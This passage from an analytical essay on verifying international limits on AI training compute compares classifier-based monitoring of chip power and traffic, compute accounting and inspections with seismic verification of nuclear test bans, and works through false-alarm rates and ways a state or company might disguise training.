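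An honest service may be inefficient, though. If inference ran at half the utilisation of training, as in Scher and Thiergart's example, the same cluster would serve only 43 million tokens a second. The gap between serving and training would shrink from a factor of three to one and a half, and the verifier would have to know the service's normal efficiency quite well to notice it.

Training uses three times as much energy per token as generating text only when both jobs use the chips equally well, and differences in efficiency can reverse the comparison. In the *Olmo 3* measurements, text generation used about 1 percent of the chips' peak arithmetic. If training uses 40 percent, generating a token takes (2/0.01)/(6/0.40), or about 13, times as much chip time as training on it. Even if the chips drew only half as much power while generating, generating a token would use nearly seven times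 as much energy as training on it. Commercial services that handle many users together are much more efficient than this.

Rahman and Tajdari argue that if secure hardware protects the readings, the remaining ways to disguise training waste so much computing that they would be uneconomic at the scale of the largest models. A disguise that doubled the computing would add about $350 to a set of experiments the size of theirs and about $200 million to a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. But the added cost is the same share of the budget in both cases, and they did not test any run near 10²⁶ FLOP.

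The argument works better against a company than against a state. Scher and Thiergart discuss a different restriction, on how models may behave, and consider a state that would spend more to get around it than the model originally cost to train. But even a state has to find the extra chips or wait longer. At the speed assumed earlier, 1,500 H100s need 19 days to perform 10²⁴ operations. A 20 percent penalty raises that to 23 days, and a 100 percent penalty raises it to 39. The extra time gives the verifier more readings and more chances for an inspection.

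A disguise may also leave traces on another instrument. Rahman and Tajdari compared a GPU's power counter with a wall meter. During ordinary AI and scientific jobs, the counter left 68 to 80 watts unaccounted for on average. During several disguised jobs it left 180 to 230 watts, because the disguise kept the CPU busy. A verifier with both meters could have noticed the difference, which might help detect the disguises that their classifier often missed.

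### Where training and inference overlap

Much current training includes inference, but the energy argument assumes that each job is one or the other. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a problem, and a program or another model scores them. The training software then adjusts the weights to make good answers more likely, and the updated model writes the next batch. Writing the answers is inference, and *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers do it with the same software they use to serve customers.

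When the answers are long, writing them takes most of the training time. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports that writing answers of up to about 16,000 tokens took 84 percent of the time for a model learning to code and 91 percent for one learning mathematics. With a limit of 32,000 tokens or more, the share was above 95 percent. *SortedRL* (2026) gives a lower figure, 70 percent of computing resources at 16,000 tokens. In one method described in *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026), a typical step lasted 413 seconds, and the weight update took about 10 of them. Writing and judging answers took most of the rest.

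Reinforcement learning can also use most of a project's training compute. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes two models adapted to Cantonese. Reinforcement learning used 1,697 GPU-hours, while their other training stages used 327 in total. In the main stage of reinforcement learning, writing answers took 81 percent of a typical step for the smaller model and 87 percent for the larger one.

The share of time spent on generation depends heavily on the task. During a short first stage for the larger Cantonese model, training took 41 percent of the time and generation 23 percent. Gholipour and colleagues found generation shares of 49 percent in their own test with fairly short answers and 58 percent with longer ones. In the earlier studies they review, the share ranges from about 70 to over 90 percent.

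These are mostly shares of time, and the shares of arithmetic look very different. If the software trains once on every token the model writes, generation takes 2N operations per token and training 6N, so generation accounts for only a quarter of the arithmetic. It takes longer because the chips spend much of that time waiting for memory. Developers often discard answers that would teach the model nothing. If training uses a fraction f of the tokens, generation's share of the arithmetic is

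2 / (2 + 6f),

or 50 percent when f is one third. A limit that counts operations could therefore treat a run as mostly training, while a classifier that reads the chips every second would label it mostly inference.

The setup in *Olmo 3* shows how this might look to a verifier. For the model with 32 billion weights, 20 servers generated answers and 8 did the training, and the training servers spent three quarters of their time waiting for answers. The developers estimate that inference took about 5 times as much computing as training for this model and 14 times as much for a smaller one. These estimates are rough, since the calculation that gives 14 for the smaller model gives 10, not 5, for the larger. A classifier that labelled 20 of the 28 servers as inference would correctly identify what their chips were doing but miss that the purpose of the job was training.

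A verifier might still find a difference in the traffic. Gholipour and colleagues stress that writing answers for training "is not ordinary serving", because each round of answers feeds an update and the servers then need the new weights. At 2 bytes per weight, a full copy of the 32-billion-weight model is 64 GB. Updating it every 1,000 seconds, about the average step length in one of the main *Olmo 3* runs, would require an average of 64 MB a second for each copy. A public service doesn't need to replace its whole model every quarter of an hour. Nobody seems to have tested a classifier on this difference, and Rahman and Tajdari don't describe any of the training runs they list as reinforcement learning.

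Generation and training can also take place months apart. Developers often have one model write text, called synthetic data, and later train another model on it. In distillation, a small model learns from the output of a larger one. If the larger model has N₁ weights and the smaller N₂, and the smaller trains once on everything the larger has written, generation's share of the arithmetic is

2N₁ / (2N₁ + 6N₂).

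The share is 60 percent with 32 billion and 7 billion weights, and 94 percent with 405 billion and 8 billion. Scher and Thiergart warn that weight updates could become a small part of the computation used in training.

No reading taken while a model writes text can show whether anyone will later train on it, but rules can specify whether the computing used to write it counts as training compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the EU's AI Act applies to developers. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, developers have to include synthetic data generation when they estimate training compute. For a distilled model, the original model's compute counts as well, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations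 for general purpose AI models* (2025). The act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. If a model took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and its training text took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to write, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP would exceed that threshold only because the text is included. To check that total, a verifier would need records of where the text went, which power and traffic readings don't provide.

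An explosion does not gradually become an earthquake. It may release stored stress, and the records may be too poor to interpret, but within a second a device has either gone off or not, and the tester cannot change that afterwards.

### Sealed seismometers and the prover's own chips

Even a signal that the operator can't change is useless if the operator can falsify the reading. Seismic readings are harder to falsify because the waves cross borders and reach instruments that the tester doesn't control. Stations in the treaty's network have seals and tamper detectors, and they sign their data digitally so that the data centre in Vienna can detect alterations. A country might still interfere with a station on its own soil, but the false record would have to agree with records from abroad. Bowers and Selby note that many stations outside the treaty network also share their data online. Checking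 records against each other works least well for very small events, such as the one near Lop Nor in 2020, because few stations record them well.

Chip readings come from the prover's own hardware. Monfared and colleagues point out that even the H100 has no sealed log of its use. Anyone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the chip's counters. Outsiders can't inspect the chip's built-in software because the manufacturer keeps it closed. Some processors have protected areas meant to keep the computer's owner out, but researchers have repeatedly broken into them. Nvidia offers a similar protected mode on the H100 but says it isn't meant to withstand advanced physical attacks, which a state that owns the building would have plenty of time to attempt.

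Rahman and Tajdari's results depend on secure hardware, which would also have to prevent the operator from resending old readings. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips would take one to three years, and that designing more secure chips and replacing most of those in use would take two to five.

External meters avoid some of these problems because the verifier can help design and guard them. Baker and colleagues think such sensors could be added to existing chips, but they say suitable sensors and tamper-proof server enclosures still need research. A meter on the power cable could also expose a false reading from the chip's own counter. If the counter shows 300 watts and the cable carries 700, either the counter is wrong or something else is using the power. Neither instrument would show what a job is for.

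## From a classifier's score to a finding of violation

Even when the readings are trustworthy, someone has to decide whether a high score justifies an accusation. Seismologists have worked for decades with measurements that are suspicious but inconclusive, and they reach a judgement in stages. Verifiers of computing would probably need similar stages, because even when a classifier has a low error rate, most of its alarms can be false.

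### How seismologists reach a judgement

About 5,000 events a year, or about 14 a day, remain after the IDC's screening. Nobody could study all of them in depth, so analysts have to pick out the few that deserve it. They can do this by combining several discriminants into one number.

If they have records of both explosions and earthquakes, they can calculate a likelihood ratio, which compares how often each kind of source produces the observed measurements. Take two independent discriminants, x₁ and x₂, scaled so that earthquakes average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Explosions average μ₁ and μ₂ with the same spread. Then

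ln(likelihood ratio) = (μ₁x₁ − μ₁²/2) + (μ₂x₂ − μ₂²/2).

If explosions average 3 and 2 on the two measurements, an event that measures 2 and 1 has a log-likelihood ratio of 1.5, which means an explosion is about 4.5 times as likely as an earthquake to produce those values. But if earthquakes outnumber explosions by 1,000 to 1, the event is still about 220 times as likely to be an earthquake as an explosion.

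A suspicious event then gets a special study, in which analysts gather records from stations outside the treaty network and model the waves. The two *Kursk* explosions of 2000, 136 seconds apart, needed one because they were in the Barents Sea, not far from Russia's nuclear test site on Novaya Zemlya. Several researchers read the first motion of the larger explosion as a pull, which suggested an implosion, so a rule based on first motion alone could have given the wrong answer. Bowers and Selby trace this to narrow-band filters, which make a slow onset easy to misread. With more suitable filtering, the first motion was a push. The spectrum also had regular peaks that matched the pulsing gas bubble of an underwater explosion, and the peaks and the depth together implied a size of about five tons of TNT.

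Special studies can also clear a suspicious event. In September 2004 the press reported a mushroom cloud in North Korea and seismic signals that might be connected to it. The only seismic event analysts found in the area was more than 100 km from the reported cloud. North Korea said it had been carrying out demolition for a hydroelectric project, at a site away from both. Observers later agreed that the cloud was probably natural.

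The IDC supplies data and bulletins for such studies, but governments draw the conclusions. Some have their own seismologists, such as Bowers and Selby, who work at the laboratory that runs Britain's national data centre. A government that remains suspicious can ask the other state for an explanation. Once the treaty is in force, it could also request an on-site inspection, which at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council would have to approve. Without the radioactive evidence an inspection might find, a dispute can remain unresolved for years, as the one over the 2020 event near Lop Nor has.

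### Ten forbidden runs among 10,000 jobs

Take the earlier example of 10,000 computing jobs, 10 of them forbidden training runs, but with the error rates of the classifier that Rahman and Tajdari built. If its rates for single windows, 98.9 percent recall and 3.06 percent false positives, held for whole jobs, it would flag

10 × 0.989 ≈ 10 forbidden runs and

9,990 × 0.0306 ≈ 306 permitted jobs.

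About 3 percent of the alarms would be real, compared with 97 percent in Rahman and Tajdari's data. An inspector who investigated one alarm a day would need more than ten months to find the ten runs.

If the verifier set a stricter threshold that caught only 8 of the 10 runs, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.08 percent for half the alarms to be real. Rahman and Tajdari's data can't show whether any threshold achieves this, because they include only 537 runs of permitted work. Even if a strict threshold flagged none of those runs, the true rate could be as high as 0.56 percent, at 95 percent confidence, which would mean 56 false alarms. To establish a rate of 0.08 percent, a verifier would need about 3,700 independent permitted jobs with no false alarms.

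A long job provides many windows, so the verifier might check three and require a flag in all of them. If the errors were independent, a permitted job would fail this test about 0.003 percent of the time. False alarms would fall from 306 to fewer than one, and the verifier would still catch 97 percent of the forbidden runs.

Windows from one job are not independent evidence. An inference program that resembles training for 30 seconds will probably resemble it for the next 30. If half of the false alarms came from programs that the classifier misclassifies in every window, about 153 would remain however many windows the verifier checked.

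Successive windows often share data as well. Each of Rahman and Tajdari's windows shares half its readings with the next. Kimpson's monitor requires three flags in five windows, but it starts a new five-second window every second, so the five windows together cover only nine seconds.

Accuracy stayed between 98.2 and 99.0 percent as Rahman and Tajdari lengthened the windows from 15 seconds to two minutes, which also suggests that the errors are not random. If random noise had caused them, eight times as much data should have removed most of them. The remaining errors probably come from programs that produce counter readings similar to those of training. More windows can't correct these errors, just as more seismic stations can't correct an error they all share.

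Longer monitoring also creates more chances for a false alarm. Kimpson and colleagues' search of simulated power records allowed a false-alarm rate of 1 percent for each five-minute record. A day contains 288 such records, so if errors were independent, about 94 percent of days without a violation would include at least one false alarm. A verifier therefore has to set the false-alarm rate for the whole monitoring period, as Kimpson and colleagues did in their day-long test.

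A second signal helps if it makes different mistakes. For two independent tests,

odds after = odds before × (d₁/f₁) × (d₂/f₂),

where d is the share of forbidden runs that a test flags and f is the share of permitted jobs. The odds start at 10 to 9,990, and Rahman and Tajdari's classifier multiplies them by about 32. A second test that flagged 95 percent of training and 5 percent of other work would multiply them by another 19. The false alarms would fall from 306 to 15, and 38 percent of the jobs that failed both tests would be forbidden runs.

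Network traffic would probably be a better second signal than temperature, although a tightly synchronised simulation might still fail both tests.

### Accounting for chip-hours

Under compute accounting, the prover has to explain what its chips did, and the verifier looks for unexplained time. Scher and Thiergart describe a registry in which a data centre lists its chips' activities. After the verifier checks the entries, the prover has to show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a violation. This resembles event screening, because the verifier sets aside what it can explain and concentrates on the rest.

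It would also make a classifier more useful. Suppose the prover accounts convincingly for 9,500 of the 10,000 jobs, and all ten forbidden runs are among the other 500. If the classifier were run only on those 500, it would raise about 10 true alarms and 15 false ones, so 40 percent of the alarms would be real.

Baker and colleagues describe three ways to compare the computing that took place with what the prover declared. All three depend on a separate check, such as rerunning samples, that the declared jobs ran.

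**Assume efficient use.** The verifier counts the hours during which chips were active and credits the prover with

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation).

To avoid missing hidden work, the verifier assumes a high utilisation. Suppose 1,000 H100s run for 30 days, which is 720,000 chip-hours, and the prover declares a job of 10²⁴ operations. At 50 percent utilisation, the job accounts for 556,000 chip-hours. An honest prover that reached only 40 percent would have needed 694,000, so about 139,000 chip-hours of honest work would look suspicious. If the verifier assumed 40 percent instead, a prover that secretly reached 50 percent could use those 139,000 chip-hours for 2.5 × 10²³ hidden operations.

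The main weakness is the utilisation figure, which ranges from below 1 percent to around 90 percent across different jobs and machines. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the highest utilisation achievable for each kind of job and offering technical help to provers that fall short of it.

**Estimate operations from power.** The verifier multiplies the energy used by the number of operations the chips perform per joule, and compares the result with

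operations explained = declared operations × (hardware operations / model operations).

Model operations are the ones the algorithm needs. Hardware operations also include repeated ones, which training software often uses to avoid fetching stored results from memory. The most cautious verifier would set the ratio of the two to 1, making no allowance for repeats. That works for inference, which normally has none, but it would force training jobs to run less efficiently. It also conflicts with the assumption of efficient use, because the fastest training may need repeats.

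The main weakness is that the energy per operation depends on the number format, the voltage and even the values being multiplied, all of which the prover controls. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* gives a limit on the work that this uncertainty could hide:

hidden operations ≤ [(r_high − r_low)C + ΔE] / r_hidden.

C is the number of declared operations, r_high and r_low are the most and least energy each might use, and r_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation might use. ΔE is the uncertainty in the energy used by idle chips, cooling and other overhead. For illustration, suppose 10²⁴ declared operations use between 0.7 and 1 picojoule each, a hidden operation uses at least 0.5 picojoules, and ΔE is zero. The limit is 6 × 10²³ hidden operations, provided they also fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

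With energy costs measured on Nvidia A100 chips, the worst-case limit on hidden work was 1.16 times the most work the chips could have done in the declared number format. It can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format. Real schedules may be unable to reach this limit, but one designed to match the expected energy could hide work equal to at least 0.41 times the chips' capacity. When the verifier could rerun the declared work under known conditions and impose other restrictions, the limit fell to 0.059. If that figure also held for the 1,000 H100s, about 1.5 × 10²³ operations could still be hidden in 30 days. One proposed agreement would not prohibit training of that size, but it would require approval, since the total is well above its approval threshold of 10²².

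Differences between servers leave another gap. Suppose one server can do 100 units of job A or 200 of job B in a given time, while another can do 200 of A or 100 of B. A prover could give each server the job it does best but claim the opposite assignment. It would then declare only half the work the servers did. Baker and colleagues would counter this by requiring provers to assign jobs to servers efficiently.

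**Match physical signatures.** The verifier counts active chip-hours and credits the prover with

chip-hours explained = chip-hours whose readings match those expected from a verified job.

A classifier could do the matching. The main weakness is that a prover might imitate those readings in fewer chip-hours. Matching can still help check the assumption of efficient use, because a prover who found a way to exceed the assumed utilisation might also change the job's power or traffic.

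Inflated declarations would undermine the comparison. A prover could submit almost the same job twice, or pad the code with useless calculations that it never ran. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting duplicates and inspecting the code. They expect the useless calculations to be harder to catch.

### Non-AI jobs on AI chips

A prover could also claim that the missing chip-hours were used for weather modelling. Power readings alone would not show whether this was true, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes.

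Baker and colleagues suggest moving such work to chips not specialised for AI, or doing it with neural networks so that the verifier can check it as AI work. If neither is practical, the verifier can rerun parts of it. For a simulation, the prover saves the state at intervals, and the verifier recomputes the steps between two saved states. For a program that analyses many possible drugs, the verifier repeats the analysis for a random few. If the work isn't secret, inspectors can look at the code and the results. They would also need to time the program on similar chips, because a correct answer doesn't show that the job needed all the hours claimed.

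Mining produces its own evidence, because each valid result, called a proof of work, is statistical evidence of many guesses. If a guess succeeds with probability p, then k valid results imply about k/p guesses, with a typical relative error of 1/√k. If the prover claims that a cluster makes 10¹² guesses a second, and the verifier asks for results that one guess in 10¹² produces, an hour of mining should yield about 3,600 results. That is enough to estimate the number of guesses to within about 2 percent. The guesses must include recent data that nobody could have predicted, because otherwise the prover could stockpile results in advance.

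However, the verifier can't tell from the results which machines found them. A prover could buy them from miners elsewhere, or find them on specialised mining chips, and use its GPUs for training. Even if the GPUs did find the results, this sets only a lower limit on the declared work and doesn't rule out other work on the same chips. The verifier would still need to check that the GPUs' power and traffic looked like mining.

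### After an ambiguous result

Kimpson's monitor flagged even a run that discarded every weight update and so trained nothing. He compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which triggers an inquiry but isn't itself a finding of violation. The operator may have made a mistake or had a good reason to depart from the declared work.

The lack of an alarm can be just as ambiguous. Kimpson's faulty monitor, which missed all 188 hidden episodes, also flagged only 0.17 percent of openly run training, so a test with a known training job would have exposed the fault. That test would not have caught a subtler one. When he added 18 windows of training to the 340 used to set the threshold, the monitor missed one run that trained alongside inference, but still flagged more than 99 percent of undisguised training. Test jobs therefore have to resemble the hidden work the verifier is worried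 about.

Baker and colleagues suggest responses of increasing severity. The verifier could first ask for an explanation, preferably through a permanent commission of experts from both sides. It could then check more of the suspicious site's chips, jobs and staff. If doubts remained, the prover could let the verifier's tests reveal more information, or eventually let inspectors read its code. In extreme cases the verifier could demand that some or all of the clusters shut down during the investigation, at a high economic cost. The parties could also impose partial penalties, so that a state couldn't hide one large violation among many ambiguous ones.

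Inspectors would look for different evidence in the two fields:

| Evidence | What it could show | How it could be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Underground cavity | An explosion may have taken place there | Inspectors may search the wrong place |
| Radioactive gas | The explosion was nuclear | It decays or stays trapped in the rock |
| Code and logs | What the chips were supposed to do | The operator deletes or forges them |
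| Model weights and checkpoints | A model exists, and how it was trained | The operator deletes or hides them |
| Staff | What a job was for | They don't know or won't talk |

Inspectors of a suspected nuclear test could search up to 1,000 square kilometres under the treaty, and aftershocks might help them narrow the area. They would have to hurry because xenon-133, a radioactive gas that nuclear explosions produce, has a half-life of 5.2 days, so only about 2 percent would remain after a month. Argon-37, which forms when neutrons from the explosion strike calcium in the rock, has a half-life of 35 days, so more than half would remain after a month.

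Inspectors of a data centre would already know its address, but a finished training run leaves no physical trace comparable to an explosion's. A model with 70 billion weights would fit on a portable drive. If the operator has kept checkpoints, the verifier can rerun the steps between them and estimate how much training took place. If the operator has deleted them, logs and staff testimony may be the only evidence left.

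Large AI projects usually involve hundreds of people, and a training run is hard to hide from those who work on it. If 200 people knew of a violation and each independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 87 percent. With 20 carefully chosen people and a 0.5 percent chance each, it would be about 10 percent. Baker and colleagues propose that relevant staff regularly visit a building that the verifier secures, and that all visits be the same length so the employer can't tell who reported something. Staff could also check whether the declarations match what they know of their own work, which might expose a false entry even if they didn't know about the violation.

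The prover might also refuse access. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a refusal as a violation in itself. They also suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, so the verifier couldn't act alone.
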